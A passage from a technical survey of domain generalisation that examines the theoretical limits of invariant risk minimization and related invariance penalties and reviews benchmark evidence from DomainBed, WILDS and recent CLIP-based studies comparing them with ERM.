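Even if the stable relation holds everywhere, there may be too few training domains to find it. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) works out how many domains IRM needs. In its model, a yes/no label produces some stable features, whose distribution given the label is the same in every domain, and d_e unstable ones, whose averages given the label differ between domains. The paper proves that, for linear models with unlimited examples from each of E training domains, the ideal IRM objective selects the predictor that uses only stable features if and only if E > d_e.

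IRM can accept a combination of features that are each unstable. Suppose that photographs of malignant lesions tend to contain a ruler and have dim lighting, and that a network scores both features. In hospital A, the ruler score averages 2 for malignant lesions and −2 for benign ones, and the lighting score averages 1 and −1. In hospital B, the two scores swap averages. All scores have a variance of 1, and half the lesions are malignant. Neither feature passes the invariance test, but their sum averages 3 for malignant lesions and −3 for benign ones in both hospitals. The best classifier on the sum is therefore the same in both, so IRM accepts it.

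Suppose the stable feature, the look of the lesion, averages 1 for malignant lesions and −1 for benign ones, again with variance 1. Alone, it is right 84% of the time in any hospital. Combined with the sum of the ruler and lighting scores, it is right 99% of the time in A and B, so IRM selects the combination. In a hospital C, where rulers and dim light are mildly associated with benign lesions and both scores average −1 for malignant ones, the combination is right only 20% of the time.

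A third training hospital would solve this problem if, for example, both scores averaged 2 for malignant lesions there, because the sum would then average 4. But with three unstable features, three hospitals would again leave such a combination. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) reports the same ambiguity in simulations. With two domains, two sets of features both appeared invariant, and a third domain ruled one out. The remaining set was sometimes the smaller one and sometimes the larger, so preferring the simpler explanation would not have reliably identified it.

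The threshold E > d_e need not apply to every problem. In simulations by Arjovsky and colleagues with ten causal and ten non-causal features, IRM estimated the causal weights more accurately than ERM using three domains, including one for choosing the penalty weight. But those domains differed in only one parameter. Real domains are more likely to differ in several unrelated ways, which is the case the threshold describes.

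Neural networks are not linear, and for them Rosenfeld and colleagues found a worse problem. They constructed a predictor that looks invariant and isn't, as follows:

1. Draw a ball around each training domain's typical values of the unstable features, large enough to hold almost all its examples.
2. Inside the balls, predict from the stable features only.
3. Outside them, predict exactly as ERM would.

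The IRM penalty for this predictor is tiny and shrinks exponentially with the number of unstable features, so the penalty barely distinguishes it from a truly invariant predictor during training. In a new domain moderately far from the training domains, almost every example falls outside the balls, and the predictor behaves like ERM. If the unstable features there have the opposite relationship to the label, it is wrong almost every time. The same construction works against REx and similar penalties.

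The theorem removes the guarantee by proving that such a predictor exists and scores well, but it doesn't prove that ordinary training of a network would find it. Rosenfeld and colleagues add that the guarantee would return if the training domains covered the whole range of possible domains, but then ERM or group DRO should do about as well.

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* also points out that several predictors can be invariant across the training domains, and that IRM picks the one with the lowest training error, which may not generalise best. And with a finite number of examples, a truly invariant predictor may not look invariant in the data.

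### How many domains suffice

Two recent papers drop the causal assumptions and study what any learner could guarantee about a new domain. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, assume only that some classifier in the available family has a tolerable error, say at most 30%, in every domain. The learner sees n domains drawn at random from a large population and must find a classifier whose error is also tolerable in nearly all the others.

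The number of training domains needed depends on the domain shattering dimension. A family of classifiers shatters a set of domains if it can produce every pattern of success and failure on them. For three domains there are eight patterns, from good on all three to bad on all three. The dimension d is the size of the largest set that the family can shatter. After training on n domains, with high probability, the share of new domains on which the learned classifier fails is at most about d·log²(n)/n, leaving out constants. A lower bound shows that no method can do much better than d/n in general, so there is no useful guarantee when n is no larger than d.

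The dimension is 1 when all the domains are sufficiently similar, and it is never much larger than the VC dimension, the standard measure of how flexible a family of classifiers is. Large neural networks have a very high VC dimension, so the useful cases are those where the domains are similar.

The method behind the upper bound minimises the error in the worst training domain, as group DRO does. Ordinary ERM can fail here. Suppose one classifier has a 30% error in every domain, and another has no errors in half the domains and a 50% error in the rest. ERM chooses the second because its average error is 25%, even though it does no better than a coin toss in half of the domains.

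Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026), in *Rural Readiness*, also drop the assumption that domains are random draws. They take up the case of the remote population from *Representation via Representations*. If all the observed populations are identical and the new one is very different, the data give no reason to expect success, so an unconditional guarantee is impossible. They replace it with a relative one:

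1. Discard every classifier whose error exceeds a threshold on any observed population.
2. Keep the remaining classifiers as a benchmark.
3. Require the learned classifier to do about as well on the new population as the *worst* member of the benchmark.

The guarantee is strong if the observed populations rule out every classifier that would do badly on the new one, and very weak otherwise. For example, a classifier that recognises a rash by its texture and one that recognises it by its redness may both pass on skin types 1 and 2. Redness is hard to see on very dark skin, so for type 6 the guarantee is only as good as the redness classifier's performance there.

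The strict version of the guarantee requires training data in proportion to the number of observed populations. If the benchmark also allows classifiers that fail on a small fraction of those populations, such as 1%, the amount of data needed no longer grows with the number of populations. However, when domains are drawn at random, the number of domains needed still grows with the domain shattering dimension. In the worst case, a small labelled sample from the new population does not reduce the need for source data until it is large enough to train a model by itself.

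Splitting a dataset by race or sex gives very few domains. If a dataset records two sexes and a developer holds out one, only one training domain remains, and an invariance penalty needs at least two to compare. With five racial categories, holding out one leaves four, which in the linear theory of Rosenfeld and colleagues is enough for at most three unstable features. Racial categories are also not random draws from a large population of races, as the bound by Dwork, Hu and Shao would require. Hospitals, reviewers or counties fit that description much better.

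A developer could split the four groups further by age, region and clinic, into perhaps a hundred domains. This would help expose features that are unstable across ages or regions. But none of the domains would include members of the fifth group, so a feature that is stable across all of them may still behave differently in that group. Arjovsky and colleagues also warn that dividing a dataset by arbitrary variables can create spurious correlations and destroy the invariance of interest. Each domain needs enough examples, too. Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, derives a required number per domain that falls as domains are added, but never below a fixed minimum.

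### Matching features when groups differ

DANN, CORAL and MMD push towards marginal invariance, which has a different justification from the causal one. It comes from a bound that an earlier team proved for domain adaptation and that Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, examine. Leaving out a term for the limited sample size, it reads

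$$\text{error}_{\text{new}}\ \le\ \text{error}_{\text{old}}+\tfrac12\,\text{distance}(\text{old},\text{new})+\lambda^*.$$

The distance measures how different the inputs look in the two domains, and λ* is the smallest combined error that any single classifier can reach on both (it is unrelated to the penalty weight λ). Matching the features shrinks the distance, and training shrinks the error on the old domain, so the error on the new domain should also fall.

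The argument can fail because matching can increase λ*. Zhao and colleagues give an example with one input, x. In the old domain, x is spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the label is 1 when x is above −1/2. In the new domain, x is spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 when x is below 3/2. The rule "1 if x is between −1/2 and 3/2" is perfect in both domains, so λ* is 0. Adding 1 to every old input and subtracting 1 from every new one makes the two input distributions identical, both spread evenly between 0 and 1. But the label is 1 in the upper half of that range for the old domain and in the lower half for the new one. Any classifier is therefore wrong in exactly one of the two domains at each point, so its two error rates always add up to 100%.

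Half the labels are 1 in both of these domains, so the failure doesn't depend on prevalence. Unequal prevalence brings a further problem, which no choice of features can avoid. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove it in a few lines. Suppose a model labels the same share q of people as ill in two groups, whose prevalences are a and b. If 30% of a group are ill and the model flags only 10%, at least 20% of the group are ill people whom it missed. In general, a group's error rate is at least the difference between its prevalence and q. Adding the two groups gives

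$$\text{error}_A+\text{error}_B\ \ge\ |a-q|+|b-q|\ \ge\ |a-b|.$$

If a model must flag the same share of two groups with prevalences of 10% and 30%, its error rates for the two groups add up to at least 20 points, so at least one group has an error rate of 10% or more. A model that flags 20% of each group is wrong about at least 10% of each. One that flags 10% could be perfect for the first group and wrong about 20% of the second. Always answering "healthy" gives error rates of 10% and 30%, a total of 40 points, so the best possible model under this constraint only halves that total.

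The bound applies to any representation with exact marginal invariance, meaning that its features have the same distribution in both groups. Any classifier that uses only those features flags the same share of each group. In practice, penalties match the feature distributions only partly. If the shares flagged differ by 5 points, the minimum falls from 20 points to 15.

In domain generalisation, the penalty compares only the training groups, so the bound constrains the model's errors on those groups. It constrains errors on an unseen group only if the match extends to that group. But if marginal invariance does transfer, it can force errors when prevalence differs. Suppose both training groups have a prevalence of 10% and the model correctly flags 10% of each. If the match also holds in a new group with a prevalence of 30%, the model flags 10% there too and is wrong about at least 20% of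 its members. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes from a related bound that methods of this type are fundamentally flawed when label distributions differ.

The bound does not apply to other forms of invariance. CDANN matches features within each label, so the share of positive answers can differ between groups, and IRM and REx don't require equal shares either. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) notes that requiring equal error rates across groups, unlike requiring equal shares, does not rule out a perfect predictor. Zhao and Gordon also show that if the best decision rules in two groups are close, matching the features brings the groups' error rates close together. The form of invariance therefore matters in studies that enforce invariance to race or skin tone in medical images.

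Prevalence also affects the causal argument in diagnosis from photographs. A lesion's appearance is an effect of the disease, so, like the visible sign, the same appearance indicates a higher risk where the disease is more common. Rosenfeld and colleagues can treat such effects as stable predictors because their model gives every domain the same prevalence. In that model, prevalence enters the log-odds of disease only as an added constant, −2.2 at a prevalence of 10% and −0.85 at 30%. Correcting the constant for a new group requires knowing the prevalence in that group.

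### When the best answer depends on the domain

All these methods, including ERM, look for one function from inputs to labels that works in every domain. Under concept shift, such a function may not exist. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studies this case, which it calls posterior drift. Its conference version, *Domain Generalization: A Tale of Two ERMs*, argues that researchers have found ERM hard to beat mainly on datasets with covariate shift.

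Their alternative is domain-informed ERM. It minimises the same average error, but the model receives a second input m that describes the domain:

$$\min_f\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac1{n_i}\sum_{j=1}^{n_i}\ell\big(f(x_{ij},m_i),\,y_{ij}\big).$$

Here N is the number of training domains and n_i is the number of examples in domain i. The description m could be the age of the person who labelled a sentence, or a sample of unlabelled inputs from the domain.

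With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, extra information can't hurt, and Zhu and colleagues prove that domain-informed ERM can reduce the error rate by at least γε/2. Here ε is the probability that two randomly chosen descriptions lead to different best answers for the same input, and γ is a lower limit on how much more probable the best answer is than the runner-up when the model knows the description m.

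Suppose half of all annotators are young and half are old. The two groups lean opposite ways on half of the sentences and the same way on the other half, always by 70% to 30%. Then γ = 0.4 and ε = 0.25, which guarantees a gain of at least 5 points. The actual gain is 10 points, because knowing the annotator's age lowers a model's best possible error rate on the disputed sentences from 50% to 30%.

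They tested this on three tasks with different amounts of concept shift:

| Task | Domain | Description given to the model | Ordinary ERM | Domain-informed ERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a sentence, five levels | Annotator | Demographic profile | 49.1% | 90.5% |
| Star rating of an Amazon review | Reviewer | 20 other reviews by the same person | 72.2% | 73.4% |
| Object in a picture, small CLIP network | Image style | Short text such as "a pencil sketch" | 95.0% | 95.4% |
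| Object in a picture, large CLIP network | Image style | The same | 98.6% | 98.6% |

In the sentiment task, 1,481 annotators labelled the 59,235 training sentences and 878 labelled the 1,419 test sentences, with four or five labels per sentence. They disagreed about 40% of the time. One sentence about old people's appearance drew two votes for "very positive", two for "somewhat positive" and one for "very negative". The invariance methods did no better than ERM. IRM scored 48.1% and CORAL 48.4%, while ERM and Group DRO both scored 49.1%. None of these models has information at test time about whose label it has to predict, so it makes little difference which of them a developer picks.

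The jump to 90.5% is surprisingly large. It requires the model to predict which side of a disagreement a person will take from a profile of details such as age and the region where they grew up. A profile detailed enough for that may come close to identifying the individual, so the result is weak evidence that age or region alone explains the labels.

The Amazon result is a more careful test of new people, since none of the 1,334 test reviewers appeared in training. The gain was 1.2 points on average, about the same as the run-to-run variation of ordinary ERM (±1.1). Accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile, a measure of performance for poorly served people, rose from 55.1% to 56.4%.

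The pictures served as a control because a dog is labelled a dog in any style. In theory, a sufficiently flexible model should gain nothing on them, and the gains were mostly smaller for larger networks. The largest gain, 1.6 points, came with a small network called DINOv3.

Domain-informed ERM is unlikely to help a group that never occurred in training, because the model needs m at test time. If m is a new racial category, the network can't have learned what it implies. An ordered scale is a little better, since a network trained on skin types 1 to 5 could extend the trend to type 6, but nothing in the data confirms that the trend continues. A text description could also place a new group near familiar ones. The picture task worked that way, since the classifier had not seen the held-out style's description before. But that task had little or no concept shift, so it doesn't show that a model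 can infer from a description how a new group's labels differ.

When no description of the new domain is available, Zhu and colleagues suggest using unlabelled data from it. This goes beyond strict domain generalisation, and the model still has to learn how a set of unlabelled inputs relates to the right way of labelling them. On Amazon, it had 1,252 training reviewers to learn this from, but with four racial groups it would have only four examples.

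*Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (2026) takes a different approach that needs no description at test time. It models each domain's effect on the label during training, then looks for the predictor that uses only the input and is closest, on average, to the best predictors for the individual domains. This is sensible when a new domain resembles a random draw from the same population, but the average may be a poor guide for a group whose labels differ from those of all the others.

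## What the standard benchmarks found

In theory, invariance methods help under some shifts and hurt under others, so step 1 of the argument, that they do not beat ERM, needs empirical support. Most of the evidence comes from two test suites, DomainBed and WILDS, with results from 2020 and 2021. More recent studies use much stronger pretrained models, and a few found large gains.

### How a benchmark run works

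PACS is a collection of images of seven kinds of object in four styles: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. The styles are the domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz released DomainBed, a software suite, together with their paper, and in it they score a method on PACS as follows:

1. Hold out one domain, say the sketches. Split each of the other three into a large part (80%) for training and a small part (20%) for choosing between models.
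2. Train 20 models on the large parts, each with randomly drawn settings, such as the learning rate and the weight of the invariance penalty.
3. Pick one of the 20 by a fixed selection rule.
4. Measure its accuracy on the sketches.
5. Repeat with each of the other domains held out, and average the four accuracies.

ERM scored 84.7% on paintings, 80.8% on cartoons, 97.2% on photographs and 79.3% on sketches, which gives 85.5% for PACS. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran the whole procedure three times with fresh random choices and reported the mean. Their published version of 2021 covers fourteen methods on seven datasets and required 58,000 trained models. (The 45,900 networks mentioned earlier belong to the first version, which had nine methods.)

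They compared three selection rules:

- **Training-domain validation** picks the model with the highest accuracy on the small parts of the training domains. This makes sense if the new domain resembles the old ones.
- **Leave-one-domain-out validation** trains extra models that each omit one training domain, and picks the settings with the best average accuracy on the omitted domains. This makes sense if all domains come from one larger population.
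- **Test-domain validation** picks the model with the highest accuracy on a small part of the held-out domain itself. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call it an oracle and do not regard it as a valid way to benchmark, since a real developer has no such data. It gives an idea of what a better rule could achieve.

### DomainBed's results

On every dataset except the two with handwritten digits, all methods start from the same ResNet-50, an image network pretrained on labelled photographs from ImageNet. The table gives percentage accuracy on held-out domains under training-domain validation.

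| Dataset | Domains | Classes | ERM | IRM | DANN | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Three mixes of colour and label | 2 | 51.5 | 52.0 | 51.5 | 51.5 |
| Rotated MNIST | Digits turned by 0 to 75 degrees | 10 | 98.0 | 97.7 | 97.8 | 98.0 |
| VLCS | Four photograph collections | 5 | 77.5 | 78.5 | 78.6 | 78.8 |
| PACS | Four image styles | 7 | 85.5 | 83.5 | 83.6 | 86.2 |
| OfficeHome | Four image styles | 65 | 66.5 | 64.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 |
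| Terra Incognita | Four camera locations | 10 | 46.1 | 47.6 | 46.7 | 47.6 |
| DomainNet | Six image styles | 345 | 40.9 | 33.9 | 38.3 | 41.5 |
| Average | | | 66.6 | 65.4 | 66.1 | 67.5 |

CORAL had the highest average of the fourteen methods, 0.9 points above ERM. The other invariance methods averaged less than ERM, with CDANN and V-REx at 65.6% and MMD at 63.3%. Group DRO averaged 64.8%.

A few datasets account for most of these differences. The methods score almost the same on the two datasets of digits, which narrows the gaps between their averages. On the other five datasets, CORAL leads ERM by an average of 1.3 points. IRM trails ERM almost entirely because of DomainNet. Without it, IRM would average 70.6% and ERM 70.9%. MMD scored only 23.4% on DomainNet, and its runs there varied widely, with a standard error of 9.5 points.

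The choice of rule moved the scores more than the choice of method did:

| Selection rule | ERM | IRM | DANN | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 66.6 | 65.4 | 66.1 | 67.5 |
| Leave-one-domain-out validation | 63.2 | 62.0 | 63.4 | 65.0 |
| Test-domain validation (oracle) | 68.7 | 66.9 | 67.7 | 69.2 |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that no method improves on ERM's average by more than one point under any of the selection rules, but in their own figures CORAL leads by 1.8 points under leave-one-domain-out validation, mostly because of Terra Incognita, Colored MNIST and OfficeHome. The lead on OfficeHome is the steadiest, at 2.0 to 2.8 points under the three rules, though these rules choose from largely the same trained models. In the paper's first version, which used separate runs, CORAL led on OfficeHome by 1.1 to 1.5 points. This small lead is the best case for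 an invariance method in DomainBed.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that none of the improvements over ERM were statistically significant at the 5% level. They explain that so many methods end up close to ERM because the random search can draw penalty weights near zero, which nearly remove the penalty.

On average, ERM also slightly beat the best scores that other researchers had published, with 81.9% across four datasets against 81.6% for the best published competitor on each. A method called RSC had a published score of 87.8% on PACS, above ERM's 85.5%, but it reached only 85.2% when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran it in DomainBed. ERM did well partly because they used a larger network. Moving from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 raised its accuracy by 3.7 points, about four times CORAL's lead over ERM. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommend ERM or CORAL to practitioners, and add that a negative result like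 theirs holds only for the setting in which they obtained it.

### WILDS on hospitals and camera traps

Telling cartoons from photographs is an artificial problem, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suggest that hospitals would make better domains. WILDS has such data. Its Camelyon17 task is to detect tumours in 455,954 images of tissue from five hospitals, with no training data from the test hospital. Its iWildCam task is to name the animal in 203,029 photographs from 323 automatic cameras, and none of the test cameras appear in the training data. Koh and colleagues trained models with ERM, CORAL and IRM on these and other datasets. For every method, they chose the settings on a validation set from domains used in neither training nor testing.

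The table shows the five datasets that have results for all three methods and whose domains are not groups of people, countries or regions. Higher scores are better throughout.

| Dataset | Domain | Measure | ERM, in-domain | ERM, new domain | CORAL, new domain | IRM, new domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | Hospital | Accuracy | 93.2 | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 |
| iWildCam | Camera | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 |
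| RxRx1 | Laboratory batch | Accuracy | 39.8 | 29.9 | 28.4 | 8.2 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | Molecular scaffold | Average precision | 34.4 | 27.2 | 17.9 | 15.6 |
| Py150 | Code repository | Accuracy | 75.4 | 67.9 | 65.9 | 64.3 |

(Macro F1 penalises both missed and mistaken identifications, and it counts rare species as much as common ones.)

CORAL beat ERM only on the new cameras, by 1.8 points. IRM did worse than ERM on all five datasets and scored about half as much as ERM on the cameras. The ranking of the methods on hospitals is less certain, because repeated runs of the same method had a standard deviation of 6 to 8 points, but neither penalty beat ERM there. The WILDS results are less favourable to invariance methods than the DomainBed results.

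In *WILDS*, the only clear gains over ERM came on the online comments, where the worst-served groups were also present in training.

### How far ERM itself falls

A method that ties with ERM has a similar drop in performance on the new domain, and in WILDS that drop is substantial. ERM's shift gap is −22.9 points on the new hospital, −16.0 on the new cameras, and between −7 and −10 on the other three datasets in the table. The hospital gap may partly reflect a difference in difficulty, since it compares images from the training hospitals with images from another hospital. The comparison is cleaner in RxRx1, where a model trained on a mixture that included the test batches scored 39.8% on them, so ERM's 9.9-point drop comes from the shift.

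These drops are probably larger than a typical real-world shift would cause, because Koh and colleagues included only datasets on which ERM's performance dropped a lot. They left out others, such as object recognition from cars in different locations, because the drop was small.

Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in the newer benchmark *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, also compared models on the same test data, using models that combine inputs such as video and sound. To measure what was achievable, they trained a model directly on data from each test domain. On cooking videos from a new kitchen, ERM with video and sound averaged 59.8%, against 71.1% for the model trained on that kitchen. In diagnosing motor faults under new operating conditions, the figures were 69.9% and 99.9%.

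ERM's drops in accuracy on new domains come from ordinary training on a few domains, so they are not evidence against invariance. The benchmarks also don't show a general collapse in models trained with an invariance penalty. On DomainNet, IRM scores 33.9%, seven points below ERM, but random guessing among 345 classes would score 0.3%. On PACS, DANN scores 83.6%, where guessing would score 14%. IRM comes closest to collapse on the cell images of RxRx1, with 8.2% against 29.9% for ERM. The 2020 and 2021 results therefore support only the claim that invariance penalties brought no reliable gain over ERM on these datasets, not that invariant features stop working on new domains.

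### Standings in 2025 and 2026

The largest change since 2021 is in the pretrained models. Many teams now start from CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. CLIP can classify images without further training by comparing each image with captions such as "a photo of a dog". On DomainBed's five non-digit datasets, ERM with ResNet-50 averaged 63.3% accuracy in 2021. *Harmonizing and Merging Source Models for CLIP-based Domain Generalization* (2025) reports that a mid-sized CLIP network averaged 70.3% on the same datasets without further training and 74.3% after fine-tuning with ERM.

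PACS leaves little room for improvement, since the large CLIP network reaches 98.6% with ERM. Zhu and colleagues also applied ERM to DINOv2, which was trained on images without captions or labels. Its three sizes scored 87.6%, 93.8% and 96.1%, so network size affected accuracy far more than any penalty in DomainBed did.

Several methods now beat ERM on CLIP by four or five points. The method in *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* (Lyou, Choi and colleagues, 2026) leads by a wide margin. The table shows average accuracy over the same five datasets for the mid-sized CLIP network, with one column for each of the two papers.

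| Method | *Harmonizing and Merging Source Models* | Lyou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without further training | 70.3 | 69.0 |
| ERM, whole network | 74.3 | |
| ERM, final layer only | | 75.7 |
| Merging models trained on the source domains | 79.0 | |
| CLIPCEIL, an invariance method | | 79.1 |
| CLIP-DTP, distillation with tuned prompts | | 79.2 |
| Text-anchored bottleneck | | 86.3 |

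The text-anchored method is a form of conditional invariance. For each class, it takes the list of numbers that CLIP's text encoder produces for a caption such as "a photo of a dog" and keeps this list fixed as the anchor of the class. Training has three parts:

1. It pulls the features of each image towards the anchor of its own class and away from the other anchors.
2. It aligns the average features of each class with the anchor.
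3. It rewards the features of images in the same class for pointing in the same direction.

A sketch and a photograph of a dog therefore end up close together. Unlike CDANN, the method never compares the training domains with each other.

Lyou and colleagues tested what each part contributes. With a ResNet-50 on DomainNet, accuracy was 35.5% with the first part alone and 58.3% with all three. On OfficeHome, the figures were 73.4% and 79.0%. The parts that make images of a class look alike thus raised accuracy substantially, which is good evidence that enforcing one kind of invariance can help on new image styles. Some of the gain comes from knowledge in the text encoder, since replacing the captions' anchors with random ones gave 36.4% on DomainNet, though still 76.6% on OfficeHome.

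These gains may also reflect overlap between the pretraining data and the held-out style. CLIP was trained on images from the web, where sketches and cartoons are common. Lyou and colleagues noted this problem and repeated the test with DINOv2, which they consider less affected by it. Their method still had a clear lead, while most of the others scored close to training only the final layer.

Other recent methods try to add invariance without losing what the pretrained model knows. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) reports that applying the older invariance methods directly to CLIP can make it forget much of what it had learned. Its alternative separates the features used for classification from those that describe the domain. In tests on 33 datasets, this method beat other fine-tuning methods on the datasets furthest from CLIP's training data and roughly tied with them on the closer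 ones. In *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) train the model to give images of the same class similar features across domains, while keeping the features close to those of the pretrained model. They observed that the pretrained network connected images of a class across training and test domains better before ERM than after it. Their method outperformed earlier ones on five benchmarks.

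### Whether any advantage repeats

A method's lead in one paper often shrinks when another team runs the method. IB-ERM adds to ERM a penalty on the amount of information in the features, and its published score on Terra Incognita was 56.4%. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) reports a rerun in which IB-ERM scored 50.3% and ERM scored 49.0%. On OfficeHome, IB-ERM scored 1.5 points below ERM.

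ERM's score also varies between papers. Its 49.0% on Terra Incognita in that rerun is 2.9 points above the DomainBed figure, a difference larger than most of the claimed gains. In *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), the averages on PACS are 83.8% for ERM, 83.5% for CORAL, 81.4% for MMD and 81.1% for IRM. Fishr, a relative of CORAL that matches the curvature of the loss across domains, reaches 85.5% there, which is 1.7 points above ERM in the same paper but equal to ERM's PACS score in DomainBed. Some papers still copy their baselines from the 2021 results. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* does this in its comparison tables, so its new method is measured against an older run of ERM on different machines.

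Two studies from October 2026 show how much results depend on how the methods are compared. In *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026), a method that looks for causal features beat the other methods by roughly 2 to 4 points on PACS, VLCS and OfficeHome when all of them used a frozen pretrained network. When the whole network was fine-tuned and photographs were the held-out domain of PACS, it scored 95.0%, compared with 95.1% for ERM and 95.2% for IRM. *A Controlled Evaluation of Curvature Inspired Scalar Feature Scaling for Domain Generalization* (2026) used 384 training runs to test a method that learns a separate feature scale for each training domain. The method scored between 0.8 and 3.0 points below ERM on four datasets. The study does not claim that ERM is better, because if the two methods were equally good, one would still beat the other on all four datasets one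 time in eight. Many claimed gains in this field rest on about as many datasets.

Dong and colleagues found the strongest sign of a repeatable advantage for an invariance method. They trained 7,402 networks under one protocol to compare nine methods, including ERM and JAT, which uses the gradient reversal layer from DANN at several levels of the network. JAT beat ERM in all ten comparisons of average results across action recognition, fault diagnosis and sentiment analysis, by 0.5 to 4.1 points and by 1.9 on average. The comparisons overlap, since eight reuse the same two video datasets with different combinations of inputs. MOOSA, which has no domain-matching penalty, also beat ERM in all ten, by 3.5 points on average. It trains the network on extra tasks, such as predicting one type of input from another. JAT's gains may therefore come from the extra training signal in general rather than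 from invariance between the domains.

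## Whether the comparisons are sound

Step 2 of the argument is that the comparisons between invariance methods and ERM were fair. Researchers have found several flaws in these comparisons. Some put invariance methods at a disadvantage, and others make all methods score alike, so a tie with ERM is weak evidence that invariance methods are no better.

### Choosing a model without test data

DomainBed's main rule, training-domain validation, keeps the model with the highest in-domain accuracy, so it works against any method that gives up some of that accuracy to gain stability. In the clearest case, Colored MNIST, Krueger and colleagues found that V-REx was far more accurate than ERM in the test domain but about 16 points less accurate in the training domains, so a developer choosing by in-domain accuracy would pick ERM. Among 20 models trained with one method but different penalty weights,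 the rule can also favour those whose penalty was too weak to remove colour.

The scores that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report for Colored MNIST, averaged over the three possible test domains, fit this explanation:

| Selection rule | ERM | CORAL | MMD | V-REx | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 51.5 | 51.5 | 51.5 | 51.8 | 52.0 |
| Leave-one-domain-out validation | 36.7 | 39.7 | 36.8 | 36.9 | 40.3 |
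| Test-domain validation (oracle) | 57.8 | 58.6 | 63.3 | 67.0 | 67.7 |

IRM's lead over ERM grows from 0.5 to 9.9 points when model selection can use one test-domain evaluation per hyperparameter setting. The search had evidently produced better IRM models that training-domain validation did not select.

Colored MNIST has only three domains. Leave-one-domain-out validation holds out one for testing and another for validation, so each trial model trains on a single domain. Most invariance penalties work by comparing training domains and have nothing to compare in these trials, so the validation results can't be used to distinguish good penalty weights from bad ones.

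Colored MNIST is artificial, but *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) reports the same conflict in Camelyon17, the tumour-detection task from WILDS. The researchers took ten networks trained by the dataset's creators and retrained only the final layer of each, using ten random seeds and one to ten passes through the data, which produced 1,000 models. For nearly all ten networks, longer training slightly raised accuracy on the training hospitals and lowered it on the new hospital. About 24,000 further models, trained to rely on different features from one another, covered a wider range and showed more clearly that accuracy on the new hospital rose with accuracy on the training hospitals up to a point, then fell.

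Teney and colleagues saw inverse patterns between in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy, to varying extents, on four of five other datasets. They also showed why an earlier large study had seen none. When they kept only the models trained for ten passes, in-domain accuracy barely varied, and the trade-off was no longer visible. A study that keeps only the models with the best in-domain accuracy would also miss it. How often real tasks involve such a trade-off is still unknown.

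Model selection explains only part of the tie with ERM, though. On DomainBed's six other datasets, ERM beat IRM by an average of 3.7 points and V-REx by 2.1 even under test-domain validation. That rule does not give a strict upper limit on accuracy, because it considers only the final state of each training run, and IRM scored lower on DomainNet under it (28.0%) than under training-domain validation (33.9%). But WILDS chose its settings on separate domains, which should reduce the bias towards in-domain accuracy, and the penalties mostly scored below ERM there too.

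Across all seven datasets, ERM ranks fifth of the fourteen methods under training-domain validation, seventh under leave-one-domain-out validation and joint third under test-domain validation. CORAL comes first under all three. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz mention other selection rules from earlier work, such as tuning the settings on a separate dataset or choosing by a training loss that includes the penalty. The second would at least not mark a model down for meeting its own training objective, but both still assume something about the new domain.

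### Tuning and chance

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that giving each method more than DomainBed's 20 random hyperparameter settings brought little improvement. The shared limit still slightly disadvantages the penalty methods, which have to spread the same 20 draws over extra hyperparameters that ERM doesn't have. Papers that propose a new method tend to be biased the other way, in favour of that method. Some do not explain how they chose their hyperparameters, so they may have used the test data. According to Dong and colleagues, DomainBed revealed that most of the gains reported before it came from inconsistent evaluation.

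The range from which settings are drawn also matters, and it may explain MMD's very low score on DomainNet (23.4%). *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, a 2024 conference paper by Yu, Zhang and colleagues, traced a related problem to an MMD setting that controls the width of the kernel. With DomainBed's range for that setting, the training loss did not fall. With a lower range, MMD scored 39.3%, the same as ERM in that experiment. The experiment also used different pretrained weights and longer training, so the range may not account for the whole recovery. Still, most of MMD's large deficit on DomainNet probably had nothing to do with invariance.

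Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran their study twice, for the 2020 version and the published 2021 version, so their figures show how much a ranking can change between two runs by the same team. The table gives each method's average lead over ERM, in points.

| Selection rule | IRM 2020 | IRM 2021 | MMD 2020 | MMD 2021 | CORAL 2020 | CORAL 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | −1.0 | −1.2 | −0.2 | −3.3 | +0.2 | +0.9 |
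| Leave-one-domain-out validation | −0.9 | −1.2 | +0.9 | −2.5 | +0.1 | +1.8 |
| Test-domain validation (oracle) | +0.3 | −1.8 | +0.5 | −1.8 | +0.2 | +0.5 |

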